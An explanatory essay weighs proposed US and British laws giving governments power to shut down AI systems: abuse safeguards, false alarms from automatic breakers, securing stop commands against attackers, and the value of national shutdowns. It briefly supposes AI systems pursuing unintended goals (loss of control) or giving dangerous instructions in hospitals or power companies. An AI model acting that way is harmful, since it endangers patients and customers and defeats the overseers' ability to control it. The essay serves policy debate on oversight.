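Some critics fear that governments would misuse a shutdown power. The headline of Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, describes the American bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since the department must first find that a covered incident has happened. The department must also keep its order proportionate and report to Congress. A company can ask the department to reconsider and can challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

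But these protections are weaker than they look. The bill counts the pursuit of any unintended goal as a loss of control, and a hostile official could apply that to many ordinary errors. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the same department decides the request. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress, and it exempts information that companies submit from public disclosure, so outsiders might not be able to judge whether an order was justified.

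The British amendment has better safeguards. Ministers would have to explain a shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If officials had closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. American lawmakers could add similar provisions and make each order expire after two weeks unless a judge renews it. Rejecting the bill would not remove the danger of abuse, because the government can already force a company to withdraw its models, as it did in June, at first without saying why. A law with narrow definitions and quick review might restrain officials more than they are restrained now.

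False alarms are a separate problem, and how much they matter depends on the fallback. If an automatic breaker stops the hospital group's AI for four hours by mistake, the backlog grows by about 570 referrals, which the 15 staff can clear in a day. The group could tolerate that once a week, but not if resetting the breaker took ten days of approval. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electricity, where one false alarm could be disastrous.

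A stop command is also a target for attackers. Criminals who stole the right password could threaten to cut off every customer of a large AI company. Developers can reduce this risk by letting one person pause a small part of the service but requiring two, in different places, to stop all of it. Requiring a second person adds some delay, so developers have to test whether they can reach both quickly at three in the morning.

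The British government's main objection is that a national shutdown would achieve little. The Cabinet Office said that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. According to Slashdot, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a UK shutdown would do little to protect people there from superintelligent systems built in America.

They are right about an attack from abroad, but not every AI emergency is one. If a model inside British hospitals or power companies starts giving dangerous instructions, disconnecting it in Britain protects patients and customers there, whatever happens elsewhere. Clement-Jones similarly calls the shutdown power a "vital safety net" for critical national infrastructure. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a further objection, that Britain would still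 rely on foreign technology. A shutdown power can't change that, but British organisations could respond by approving replacements from more than one country, including a model they can run on their own computers.
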